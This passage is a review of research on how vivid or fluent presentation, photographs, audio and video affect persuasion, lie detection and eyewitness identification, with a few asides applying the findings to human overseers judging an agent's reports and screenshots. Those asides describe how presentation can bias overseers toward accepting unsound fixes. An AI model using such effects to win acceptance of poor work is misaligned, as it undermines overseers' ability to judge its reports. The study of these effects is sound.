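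Taylor and Thompson suggested that vivid messages might have an advantage only when they have to compete for attention, because participants in a laboratory have nothing else to attend to. Taylor and Wood tested this by playing vivid and dull radio messages to people who gave them either full or divided attention. The vivid messages did no better under divided attention. Shedler and Manis used a similar method and got the same result. They did find that vivid material affected people's judgments, but better memory for the material did not seem to be the reason.

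Nearly everyone believes in the vividness effect, even though it is hard to find. Rebecca Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson offered an explanation in *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?* (1988). They gave people messages in either colourful, concrete language or plain language, then asked how persuasive each message was and how much it had influenced them. People rated the colourful messages as more persuasive in general, but those messages did not change their own attitudes more, and people did not think they had. Collins and her colleagues suggest that people find vivid messages interesting and memorable, and assume that such messages must persuade.

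Vivid presentation may also change attitudes in ways that people's stated opinions don't show. Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) studied product recalls and warnings about misleading advertisements, which are meant to turn people against something they liked. Pictures changed implicit attitudes (automatic reactions that researchers measure indirectly) more than plain text did, even when both changed stated attitudes by similar amounts. Text that evoked mental images had the same advantage over plain text, as did telling people to imagine the scene. So the effect may not require a medium richer than text.

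### The size of the average effect

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in the meta-analysis *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, statistically pooled the results of 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants in total. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to a more vivid or less vivid version of a message, then measured their attitudes (such as how much they liked a product) or intentions (such as whether they planned to quit smoking).

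The pooled effect was d = .31 for attitudes (95% confidence interval .18 to .43) and d = .39 for intentions (.23 to .56), where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. With a d of .31, a randomly chosen person who got the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

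Even these modest figures depend on which experiments are included.

| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes (d) | Effect on intentions (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | .31 | .39 |
| Without those with fewer than 35 people per group | .22 | .32 |
| Without outliers | .17 | .22 |

An effect of .17 lowers the 59% to 55%. Blondé and Girandola consider their conclusion robust because the effect remains statistically significant in every row. This is good evidence that the average effect isn't zero, but removing a few extreme results cuts that average almost in half.

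The published record may also exaggerate the effect. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of the 57 articles that met the criteria because they could not get the full text or the necessary figures. They had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and those studies probably found little or no effect. Small experiments with large effects were also overrepresented, which often happens when journals reject small experiments that find nothing. The formal test for this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola conclude from this that publication bias is unlikely, which seems too confident given how close the results were.

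Four of their own experiments, which compared photographs with text or scientific diagrams in health warnings, show why small samples matter. The effects on attitudes were .54, .54 and .45 in the three smaller experiments, which had 42, 93 and 77 participants, and −.02 in the largest, which had 142.

The same caution applies to experiments that found no effect. The meta-analysis includes one by Collins and her colleagues that had only 33 participants. Its estimate was −.11, with a margin of error from about −.78 to .56, so it could easily have missed an effect of average size.

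The pooled figures don't measure accuracy or confidence. Persuasion counts as successful whether it moves people towards the truth, as a vivid warning about smoking can, or away from it, as a vivid advertisement for a useless product can. To learn whether vividness makes people more accurate, researchers need to test it with both true and false claims, or both good and bad arguments.

### When vivid details get in the way

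Smith and Shaffer varied the quality of the arguments. They suspected that vivid details help people take in a message if they fit its point and distract people if they don't. In their first experiment, 45 students read arguments against smoking, drinking and overeating. In the plain version, alcohol slowed people's reactions and made accidents more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other described reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Readers found the two vivid versions equally vivid, but on average they recalled 6.5 arguments from the version with fitting images and 4.2 from each of the other two.

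The second experiment gave people either strong or weak arguments about whether airlines should publicise terrorist threats. If people are thinking carefully, strong arguments should convince them much more than weak ones. Vivid images that didn't fit the message narrowed that gap compared with a plain message. In signal detection terms, people became worse at discriminating between strong and weak arguments. This is similar to the dilution that may have made predictions less accurate after interviews.

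Vivid details can also make a message less persuasive. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages as if by accident, so that people were free to ignore them. The vivid messages were less memorable and less persuasive than the plain ones. One vivid message included the claim that publicising threats would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted. Smith and Shaffer think this image may have backfired, because people who imagine such an attacker on their flight will probably want to be told about the threat.

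Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) propose in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* that vividness brings more associations to mind, and that its effect depends on whether those associations are favourable. For example, a detailed picture of a product could lower someone's opinion of it by reminding them of one that broke.

Blondé and Girandola tested several of these ideas by comparing experiments. Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes in experiments where people had more positive thoughts about the message, as Kisielius and Sternthal would expect. The effect was also larger where people remembered more of the message and where the topic was positive. But only six experiments had data on both positive thoughts and attitudes, and only eight had data on both memory and attitudes. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show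 that memory or positive thoughts caused the difference.

The meta-analysis found no significant difference in persuasion between vivid details that fitted the message and those that didn't. This doesn't necessarily contradict Smith and Shaffer. If ill-fitting images make strong arguments less convincing and weak ones more convincing, average persuasion could stay the same while people get worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

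### Claims that are easy to take in

Presentation can also affect belief without stirring any emotion. Processing fluency is how easily someone takes something in, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that a claim is true. This is reasonable because familiar claims are easier to process, and a claim people have come across many times is probably more likely to be true than one somebody has just made up. But many things unrelated to truth also make a claim easier to process.

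In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

Photographs can also make claims more believable, even when they provide no evidence. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Eryn Newman, Maryanne Garry and colleagues showed people the names of famous and obscure celebrities. Some names came with a photograph of the person at work, which gave no clue to whether the person was still alive. Half the participants quickly judged whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". For the obscure celebrities, the photographs made people more likely to judge either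 claim true. If the photographs had simply made the celebrities seem more alive, they would have made the second claim less believable. Photographs also raised belief in general-knowledge claims, such as that giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump.

Newman and her colleagues suggest that a photograph makes a claim easier to picture and helps people think of things that seem to support it. A short description of the celebrity worked about as well as a photograph, so this effect doesn't depend on a richer channel either.

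In signal detection terms, a photograph that makes both a claim and its opposite seem truer biases the judge towards answering "true" without improving discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. An unbiased judge with a d' of 1 correctly classifies 69% of true claims and 69% of false ones. If photographs lower that judge's criterion for answering "true" by 0.2 standard deviations, the judge accepts 76% of true claims instead of 69%, but also accepts 38% of false ones instead of 31%. With equal numbers of true and false claims, overall accuracy barely changes. The shift matters much more if most claims are false, or if accepting a false one carries a large penalty, as it does for the overseer who loses three units on every unsound fix they accept.

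The photograph effect also depends on contrast. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), Newman and colleagues found the effect when the same people judged some claims with related photographs and others without, but not when one group saw only claims with photographs and another saw only claims without. People seem to notice that a claim is easy to process only when they have harder ones to compare it with. An overseer who gets screenshots with half of an agent's reports may therefore be more susceptible to the effect than one who gets them with every report.

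Poor presentation can count against good work for the same reason. In *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), Newman and Schwarz played people recordings of conference talks and radio interviews with scientists, in either clear or poor audio. Although the words were identical, people who heard the poor audio thought less of both the research and the researcher. The experiments didn't compare audio with text, so they don't show that listening makes people more trusting than reading. They do suggest that a richer channel adds irrelevant features that can affect a judgment in either direction, such as audio quality, which a transcript would have removed.

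### Watching a skill and feeling able to do it

Few of these experiments measured both confidence and performance. Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien's *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018) did, but it studied people's confidence in their own abilities, not in someone else's claims.

In one experiment, people watched a video of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under dishes, read a description of the steps, or just thought about the trick, for either a short or a long time. People who watched the video 20 times were more confident that they could do the trick than people who watched it once. Spending longer on reading or thinking did not raise confidence. This is some of the clearest evidence that video can raise people's confidence in their own ability in a way that text does not.

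Further experiments tested whether the extra confidence was justified. People watched someone throw a dart at a bull's-eye or do the moonwalk, either once or many times, and then tried it themselves. Those who had watched many times expected to do better than those who had watched once, but they didn't.

Kardas and O'Brien think repeated watching teaches people which steps to take but not what the steps feel like. After briefly holding the pins, people who had watched a juggling video became less convinced that they had improved. More watching would probably have strengthened their mistaken impression of improvement.

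The result may not fully apply to judging evidence, because someone who watches a video of a working payment button isn't asking whether they could repair it themselves. But they could make a similar mistake if following what happens on the screen makes them feel they understand how the repair works.

### The picture that turned out not to persuade

Research on brain images suggests that not every picture makes a claim more convincing. In *Seeing is believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel had students read short articles about invented neuroscience findings. One article argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities engage the same part of the brain, a conclusion that doesn't follow. Students rated the scientific reasoning in such articles more highly when the articles came with a brain image than when they came with a bar chart or no picture.

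The finding became popular partly because lawyers and scholars already worried that brain scans might sway juries, as they do about courtroom animations. Robert Michael, Newman, Garry and colleagues then tried to build on the finding but could not reproduce the effect. They ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, pooled the results with the original data, and reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013) that the image had little or no influence.

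Text about the brain may influence readers more than brain images do. In *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience in the text made explanations seem better, and that adding brain images to that text made no further difference.

Newman and Garry worked on both the celebrity photographs and the failed replications, so rivalry between laboratories can't fully explain why the results differed. The designs may matter more. In the replications, each person read only one article, with or without a brain image, so they had nothing to compare it with. A brain scan also does little to help someone picture the claim in an article that already discusses the brain, whereas a photograph of an unknown celebrity gives the reader something to imagine. Both explanations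 are guesses, because the studies differ in many other ways.

### How much presentation matters next to evidence

Vividness probably has a small positive effect on average, but the average is of limited use to someone judging one particular video. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) addresses this by calculating prediction intervals for 30 message design choices. A prediction interval is the range in which the effect in the next similar study is likely to fall. It is usually much wider than a confidence interval, which is the range in which the average effect is likely to lie.

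For vividness, the paper uses Blondé and Girandola's attitude data and expresses the effect as a correlation. The average is .15, equivalent to a d of about .30, and the 95% prediction interval runs from −.17 to .44. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in six new comparisons would favour the duller message, which is close to the 8 in 37 that did so in the data.

| Design choice | Average effect (r) | 95% prediction interval |
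|---|---|---|
| Text with pictures, rather than text alone | .06 | −.24 to .34 |
| Story, rather than no story | .07 | −.11 to .24 |
| Vivid, rather than dull | .15 | −.17 to .44 |
| Strong arguments, rather than weak ones | .19 | −.08 to .44 |
| More evidence, rather than less | .23 | .04 to .40 |

The row on pictures comes closest to a comparison of channels. It pools 20 comparisons with 2,452 participants, and its average is not significantly different from zero. These figures compare two versions of a message, so messages with pictures could still be convincing, perhaps mostly because of their text.

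Of the 30 choices, only two had a prediction interval entirely above zero, and one of them was giving more evidence. So the amount of evidence persuades people more reliably than vividness does. This fits the finding that handicappers and football experts grew more confident as they received more plain numbers. A video with many separate details may convince people more because it seems to contain a lot of evidence than because it is vivid.

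## Judging lies from text, sound and video

Experiments on lie detection can show both whether people believe a statement and whether they should, because the researchers know which statements are true. Persuasion experiments can usually show only whether people believe a message. Lie-detection experiments also test the popular assumption that richer channels make lies easier to detect. According to *Accuracy of deception judgments*, American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand", which makes sense only if watching people speak helps reveal whether they are lying.

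### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers ask some students to tell the truth and others to lie, for example about their opinions or something they have just seen. They record the statements and play them to other people, who judge whether each one is true. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements, each from a different speaker and lasting a little under a minute. The judges had no lie detector or special training and had to decide on the spot.

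On average, judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61.3% of true statements and 47.6% of lies. Average accuracy varied little between studies, and the more extreme averages came mostly from studies with few judgments, where chance matters more. The highest average for any group was 73%. Police officers, psychiatrists, job interviewers and others with relevant experience did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

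Bond and DePaulo argue that this ability is not trivial by the standards of their field. Truths seem more honest to judges than lies do by about 0.4 standard deviations, a larger effect than about 60% of those studied in social psychology. But these standard deviations reflect how much judges vary, so even a small difference can produce a sizeable effect if judges are much alike. The effect size also doesn't measure how often verdicts are right, which someone who has to act on one needs to know.

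### What a "lie" verdict is worth when lies are rare

Outside the laboratory, far fewer than half of all statements may be lies. Suppose an insurance office receives 1,000 statements, 100 of which are lies, and its staff judge them with average accuracy. They correctly identify 48 of the lies, but they also mistake 348 (38.7%) of the 900 true statements for lies. So of the 396 statements they call lies, only 48, or about 12%, are lies.

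A verdict of "lie" raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 12%, and a verdict of "true" lowers it to just under 9%. The staff are right about 60% of the time, but they would be right 90% of the time if they believed everyone.

Staff might become more trusting in an office where lies are rare, but that would not make their accusations much more reliable. The average d' in these experiments was 0.24. At that level of discrimination, someone who mistook only 5% of true statements for lies would catch only 8% of lies. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, that person would make 8 correct accusations and 45 false ones, so a "lie" verdict would be right 15% of the time.

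The experiments leave out most of what exposes lies in everyday life. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people described how they had discovered a lie. These people rarely mentioned how the liar behaved while lying. Most had relied on physical evidence or on what someone else told them, and the discovery often took days or months. The experiments also used recordings of real people, so they don't test whether anyone can spot synthetic speech or video.

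### What each channel adds

Most of the experiments used video with sound, but enough used other channels to allow a comparison.

| Channel | Groups of judges | Correct | Correct, adjusted for other differences between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 37 | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Sound only | 36 | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Sound with video | 212 | 54.0% | 54.0% |

People who watched silent video were barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. In experiments that presented statements in more than one channel, people were less accurate with silent video than with sound alone (d = −.37), sound with video (d = −.44) or written transcripts (d = −.28). Accuracy with transcripts, sound alone and sound with video did not differ significantly.

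Adding video to words brings no measurable gain in accuracy, and judges who get only video do worse. In the 47 comparisons between sound alone and sound with video, accuracy was an estimated .06 standard deviations higher with video, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to .11. Video may therefore help a little, but probably not much. Fewer experiments included transcripts, so those comparisons could have missed a somewhat larger difference between reading a speaker's words and hearing or watching the speaker.

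The pooled results don't show that pictures make people less accurate either, whereas interviews made predictions of students' grades much worse. Dilution may explain the difference, because people judging a stranger's one-minute statement have no cue nearly as good as earlier grades that pictures could lead them to neglect.

Some kinds of extra information help. In 21 comparisons, people who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who had not. That gain is about as large as the difference in accuracy between silent video and video with sound.

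### How channels affect trust

Channels also affect how often people judge a statement true, whether or not it is. Bond and DePaulo report this separately from accuracy. If half the statements are lies, the two figures together determine how many truths people believe and how many lies they catch:

truths believed = share judged true + share correct − 50%

lies caught = share correct − share judged true + 50%

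| Channel | Judged true | Truths believed | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 52.2% | 53% | 48% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 62% | 44% |
| Sound with video | 56.3% | 60% | 48% |

The last two columns are approximate because the averages behind them come from partly different sets of studies. They suggest that people who only hear a speaker believe more truths, but also more lies, than people who only see one. Sound improves accuracy mainly because people accuse fewer honest speakers, not because they catch more liars.

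When judges watched silent video, they thought speakers with a strong motive to be believed were telling the truth 47% of the time, compared with 54% for speakers with less at stake. In sound recordings, motivation made no significant difference to how honest people seemed. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture a liar as visibly tormented, and that an anxious speaker fits this picture even when telling the truth.

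Live conversation makes people more trusting. People judged their own conversation partners truthful 65% of the time, while people watching someone else's conversation judged the speaker truthful 56% of the time. Five studies that compared the two directly also found more trust between conversation partners. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to imply that someone they are talking to is a liar. Live conversation is the richest medium in Daft and Lengel's ranking, but taking part in it did not make people significantly better at telling truths from lies.

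The effect of text on trust is less clear. Five comparisons found that people trusted transcripts less than video with sound, but later experiments have not confirmed this.

### Why seeing the speaker adds so little

Lie detection might fail because people look for the wrong cues, or because liars and honest people behave too similarly. Many psychologists favoured the first explanation. In surveys, people all over the world say that liars avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying.

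Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond tested both explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*. They compared each cue's correlation with lying to its correlation with being judged a liar. In the table, a negative correlation means that the cue is less common among liars, or among people judged to be liars.

| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
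| Plausibility of the account | −.11 | −.47 |
| Logical structure | −.16 | −.34 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Pleasant face | −.05 | −.44 |
| Seeming nervous | .12 | .30 |

The amount of detail in an account, its plausibility and its logical structure are weak cues to lying, but a transcript preserves them as well as a video does. Eye contact and a pleasant face are visible only in pictures and are almost useless for detecting lies. This would explain why silent video is so unhelpful and why adding pictures to words makes so little difference.

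The table also shows that people don't always judge lies by the cues they say they use. Eye contact is only weakly related to their verdicts, though it features prominently in surveys. Plausibility matters much more. But people do seem to overuse some visual cues, such as a pleasant face.

To find out how much such mistakes cost, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments from uncertain cues. It breaks accuracy, measured as the correlation between verdicts and the truth, into three parts:

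accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

Predictability of lying is how well a statistical formula can tell liars from honest people using the behaviour that researchers have measured. Predictability of verdicts is how well a formula can reproduce the judges' decisions from the same behaviour, and it is low if judges are inconsistent. The match is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high if judges use the cues in roughly the right proportions. The estimates were

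.21 = .36 × .63 × .93.

Changing one term of this equation at a time shows that accuracy is limited mainly by how weakly behaviour predicts lying. If judges weighted the cues perfectly, the match would rise to 1, but accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. If their verdicts followed the cues with complete consistency, accuracy would be .33. If lying were as predictable from behaviour as the outcomes in other kinds of judgment that psychologists have analysed this way, the .36 would become .80, and accuracy would rise to .47 without any improvement in the judges.

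Hartwig and Bond inferred the match by dividing the average accuracy by the other two averages, which assumes that the errors in the two formulas are unrelated. If the errors are correlated to the extent usual in other research, the match falls to between .73 and .86. Even at .73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27. The .36 covers only behaviour that researchers thought to measure, and they may have missed useful cues. Still, the weakness of the cues seems to limit accuracy much more than people's choice of cues does.

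Hartwig and Bond conclude that teaching people which cues to watch will help less than making liars behave more differently from honest people. A more radical approach is to have judges ignore everything except one good cue, such as the amount of detail.

### Later experiments

Critics often say that students telling harmless lies have too little at stake to give themselves away. Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, used much more serious lies. Their recordings showed 20 people making televised pleas about a missing relative, and half had murdered the relative. The clips lasted 17 seconds on average. The researchers randomly assigned 231 students to a transcript, sound alone, silent video or video with sound.

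| Channel | Correct | Honest pleas believed | Killers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 54.1% | 63.4% | 44.8% |
| Sound only | 52.8% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Video without sound | 52.0% | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| Sound with video | 51.2% | 51.6% | 51.0% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in the statistical sense. But people who read transcripts judged more pleas honest, so they believed more of the innocent relatives and also more of the killers. This is the opposite of the earlier comparisons, in which people trusted transcripts less than video.

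Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, found no difference in trust. They recorded people describing a bad experience, such as an accident or a crime, that was either real or made up. 246 participants each judged eight of these accounts from sound, transcripts or video with sound. The researchers had expected video to reduce accuracy because some earlier studies suggested that pictures distract people, although others had found no effect. Accuracy was 50% with sound, 49% with transcripts and 47% with video, and these differences were not significant. In all three formats, people believed most of both the true and the made-up accounts.

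This evidence that pictures do no harm is weaker than it might seem. Participants who only heard the accounts did no better than chance, so adding pictures could hardly have made judgments less accurate. Everyone had also just answered questions about verbal cues, such as contradictions and details, which may have drawn their attention to the words even when they could see the speaker.

The channel can also change how often people lie. In *Deception and Communication Media* (Brundell, 2011), participants asked each other personal questions and could choose whether to lie in their answers. They lied in 47% of their answers when they could only hear each other, and in 39% when they used a video link. An employer who replaces video interviews with phone calls may therefore hear more lies, as well as having different evidence for judging them.

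In some of Brundell's later experiments, people detected lies better from sound alone than from sound with video. He then took recordings of two speakers and added or removed the pictures. Accuracy depended on whether the speaker had originally talked over sound or video, not on which version the judge received. If this holds more generally, some of the apparent advantage of sound may come from how people speak when nobody can see them, but two speakers are far too few to be sure. Interacting with the speaker also had no clear effect on trust or accuracy, so the experiments don't support the pooled finding that live conversation makes people more trusting.

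### Whether confident verdicts are more accurate

A judge who is right only 54% of the time could still be useful if their confident verdicts were the correct ones. An investigator could act on those verdicts and look for more evidence about the rest.

DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, pooled 18 groups of judges and found an average correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero. Judges were more confident when they judged a statement true, whether or not it was, and when they were close to the speaker. Men were more confident than women.

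If people feel surest when they believe someone, their confident verdicts will tend to be right about honest speakers and wrong about liars. Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, found this pattern. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy when the interviewee was telling the truth, but with lower accuracy when the interviewee was lying. Combining both kinds of interviewee could therefore produce an overall correlation near zero between confidence and accuracy.

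In 2019, *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* argued that the older research had tested the wrong relationship between confidence and accuracy. Most studies had correlated each judge's average confidence with that judge's share of correct answers. This shows whether confident people are better judges, but not whether a person's confident verdicts are more accurate than the same person's doubtful ones, which an investigator also wants to know.

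Suppose two judges are each right 52% of the time when they are less sure and 58% of the time when they are more sure. The cautious judge might report these levels of confidence as 55% and 65%, and the bold judge as 75% and 90%. Each judge is somewhat more accurate when more confident, but comparing the two judges' averages would suggest that confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because the bold judge is more confident and no more accurate.

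Signal detection theory predicts that whenever people can tell truths from lies at all, their more confident judgments will be more accurate. The 2019 analysis found this pattern in decisions about lying.

How much more accurate confident verdicts should be than unconfident ones depends on d'. Suppose an unbiased judge feels confident whenever an impression falls more than one standard deviation from the criterion, which happens roughly a third of the time. With a d' of 1, confident verdicts would be right 82% of the time and the others 61%. With the usual d' of 0.24, the figures would be 59% and 53%. So even if the theory is correct, confidence should be of little use in ordinary lie detection.

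Later evidence makes even this small benefit doubtful. In *The confidence-accuracy relation*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) reanalyzed data from 12 studies with 2,817 participants, using the different measures that researchers had applied. None of the studies showed a relation between confidence and accuracy on any measure. A gap of six percentage points would be easy to miss in a single study, but some sign of it should appear across 12.

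*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023), another analysis by the same researchers, suggests a reason. Across more than 45,000 judgments, differences between judges accounted for 46% of the variation in confidence but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. Some people are surer than others but no better at catching lies. An employer with two investigators who disagree about a statement shouldn't automatically side with the one who sounds more certain.

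The signal detection argument still holds for tasks where people discriminate well. But it assumes that people are more confident when the evidence is stronger, and in lie detection their confidence seems to come largely from their temperament and whether they believe the speaker.

### Confidence in different channels

Few of these findings show whether richer channels make people more confident. Brundell measured this in his first experiment, in which people questioned each other face to face, over a video link and by sound alone. After each answer, they marked a scale from −3 (very confident that it was a lie) to +3 (very confident that it was true). Their average confidence, ignoring the minus signs, was as follows.

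| Channel | Confidence when judging "lie" | Confidence when judging "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Video link | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Sound only | 1.90 | 2.04 |

The channel did not significantly affect either kind of confidence. It also did not affect accuracy, which was no better than chance in any of the three channels. In each channel, people were somewhat more confident when they judged an answer true, as in the research that DePaulo and her colleagues pooled.

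This counts against the idea that seeing someone always makes people surer of their judgment. But only 42 people took part, and Brundell notes that they may have used the scale mainly to give their verdict, without thinking much about their confidence. All three channels included the speaker's voice, so the experiment can't show whether people feel surer after hearing an answer than after reading it.

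## Eyewitnesses: live, video and photo lineups, and the confidence of witnesses

In lie detection, people's confidence is almost unrelated to their accuracy, perhaps because liars show so few signs of lying. Eyewitnesses trying to recognise a culprit have better evidence to use, their memory of a face. Police show them suspects in person, on video or in photographs, depending on the country, so researchers can also use lineups to compare these channels directly.

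In a lineup, the police place one suspect among several fillers, similar-looking people they know are innocent. The witness picks someone or says the culprit isn't there. If the suspect is guilty, the witness can err by picking a filler or nobody. If the suspect is innocent, picking anyone is a mistake, but only picking the suspect puts an innocent person at risk of prosecution.

In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) analysed a large online experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells that shows how common each outcome can be. People watched a mock crime and then looked for the culprit in a six-person lineup. These are the results when all six faces appeared at once.

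| Witness's choice | Suspect guilty | Suspect innocent |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | 64% | 7% |
| A filler | 15% | 34% |
| Nobody | 20% | 60% |

When the culprit was absent, witnesses still picked somebody about 40% of the time. The experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes counted one in six of those picks as a pick of the suspect. This is a fair estimate if all six faces fit the description equally well. Most mistaken picks then fall on fillers, and the police know at once that those picks are wrong. An innocent suspect who stands out has much less of this protection.

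### Are live lineups better?

Many lawyers and police officers have believed that witnesses do best when they see the lineup in person. Fitzgerald, Price and Valentine (2018), in *Eyewitness Identification*, found that all five countries they examined had, or once had, policies that fit this belief. New York's courts long excluded evidence of identifications from photographs. Police there would hold a photo lineup first and then, if the case might go to trial, a live one. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues' conference poster *Live Lineups Are Preferred over Photo and Video Lineups* (2019) reported a preference for live lineups in 51% of 51 identification policies.

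Fitzgerald and colleagues found no experiment that strongly supported live lineups, although there are good reasons to expect them to help. Witnesses at a live lineup can see each person's height and build, and can ask them to walk or speak. They also saw the crime in person, and people tend to remember better when the test resembles the original event. Three experiments had compared live and video lineups, using lineups with and without the culprit. Live lineups produced 4 to 6 percentage points more correct decisions in two of them and 2 points fewer in the third.

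Witnesses behave differently in front of real people. In experiments that Dent and Stephenson published in 1979, some children were too upset to finish a live lineup, and the odds of a correct identification were three times as high with photographs. Adults at live lineups looked embarrassed and spent less time on each face. All of these lineups contained the culprit, so the photographs may only have made witnesses more willing to choose someone. Other studies have also found that witnesses choose less often from live lineups, which can happen without any change in their ability to tell the culprit from innocent people.

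The best test so far is Rubinova, Fitzgerald and colleagues' *Live presentation for eyewitness identification is not superior to photo or video* (2020). They staged events in front of 1,048 prospective students and parents, who did not know they were taking part in a study, and randomly assigned the witnesses to a live, photo or video test. Witnesses saw a single person in the first experiment and a lineup of six in the second. Live presentation did not improve identification in either, even though the researchers had designed the experiments to remove the practical problems of live lineups.

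When English police had to use live lineups, fewer than half of those scheduled took place, mostly because suspects or witnesses didn't turn up. Finding fillers also took time, during which witnesses' memories faded and suspects could change their appearance.

A live lineup can also reveal whom the police suspect. Suspects tend to look anxious, and fillers who know who the suspect is may glance at the suspect or stand further away. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a test of real British lineups in which people who had not seen the crime tried to pick out the suspect. Guessing would have been right 11% of the time, and they were right for 25% of live lineups and 15% of video lineups. Only the live figure was significantly above chance. Poorly matched fillers may partly explain the higher live figure, since suitable people are harder to find for a live lineup.

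A witness who picks up on such cues is only repeating the police's suspicion, but a jury will count the identification as independent evidence. A video lineup reduces this risk because the police can refilm anyone who looks nervous.

### A richer lineup that helped

Video has no clear advantage over photographs either. In the largest comparison that Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed, witnesses identified the culprit 39% of the time from American-style photo lineups and 20% of the time from British-style video lineups. They also did better with photographs when the culprit was absent. But witnesses had to watch the whole British lineup twice, which took about six minutes, while those who saw photographs could answer immediately. The study recruited students online, and many may have stopped paying attention.

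Some richer lineups do improve discrimination. In *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose* (Meyer, Colloff and colleagues, 2023), witnesses could rotate each face on the screen. The advantage was clearest for witnesses who had seen the culprit only in profile. Their discrimination score was 1.04 with rotating faces and 0.60 with either photographs or video. (The score is similar to d', but allows culprits to vary more than innocent people in how familiar they looked.) For witnesses who had seen the culprit from the front, the scores were 1.32 with rotating faces, 1.12 with photographs and 1.00 with video. The difference between rotating faces and photographs was significant in one of the two analyses.

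These figures leave out 31 people who never rotated a face, an exclusion Meyer and colleagues had not planned. Even so, their explanation for the benefit is plausible. Witnesses could turn every face to the angle they remembered and compare the faces side by side. The videos also showed profiles, but only one person at a time and at a fixed pace. So the extra views seem to help most when witnesses can find the one they need.

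### What people believe about lineups

In *Evidence for the belief in live lineup superiority*, Price, Harvey and colleagues tested people's beliefs about lineups in two ways. First, 406 Canadian students watched a short video in which an actor played a witness to a robbery. The witness had identified the accused from a live, video or photo lineup, and each student heard about only one kind. Students rated how likely the accused was to be guilty and gave a verdict. Afterwards, they compared the three kinds of lineup directly.

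| Measure | Live | Video | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose this kind as best for their own identification | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| Expected confidence in their own identification (0 to 100) | 74 | 62 | 59 |
| Likelihood that the accused was guilty (0 to 100) | 58 | 61 | 55 |

In direct comparisons, students strongly preferred live lineups, both for themselves and for other witnesses. (The 82% comes from the 374 who chose a single kind.) Averaged over the different versions of the testimony, guilt ratings differed significantly only between video and photo lineups, and that difference was small (d = 0.31). The kind of lineup did not significantly affect verdicts or students' confidence in their verdicts.

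Even the small advantage of video may be due to chance. Only about half the students who had heard about a video lineup could correctly say afterwards which kind it was, compared with about 80% in the other two groups. When Price and colleagues asked the students what worried them about the identification, only 7% mentioned the kind of lineup.

So when people are asked to compare types of lineup, they say live ones are better, but there's no sign that this belief affects how they judge a particular case. The belief may still affect witnesses. Price and colleagues suggest that people expect to recognise a culprit more strongly in person, and so reject a live lineup if the feeling of recognition is weak. Embarrassment or fear could also lead witnesses to reject a live lineup. In one of Dent and Stephenson's experiments, the odds of identifying nobody were about four times as high when adults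 faced a live lineup openly as when they looked through a screen. The lineup was live in both cases, so this result fits discomfort better than high expectations.

### How feedback changes confidence

Witnesses at a lineup make a choice and say how sure they are, and police and jurors may use that confidence to decide how far to trust the choice. In 1998, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield drew attention to how easily feedback after the choice raises a witness's confidence, for example when an officer tells a witness that they picked the right person.

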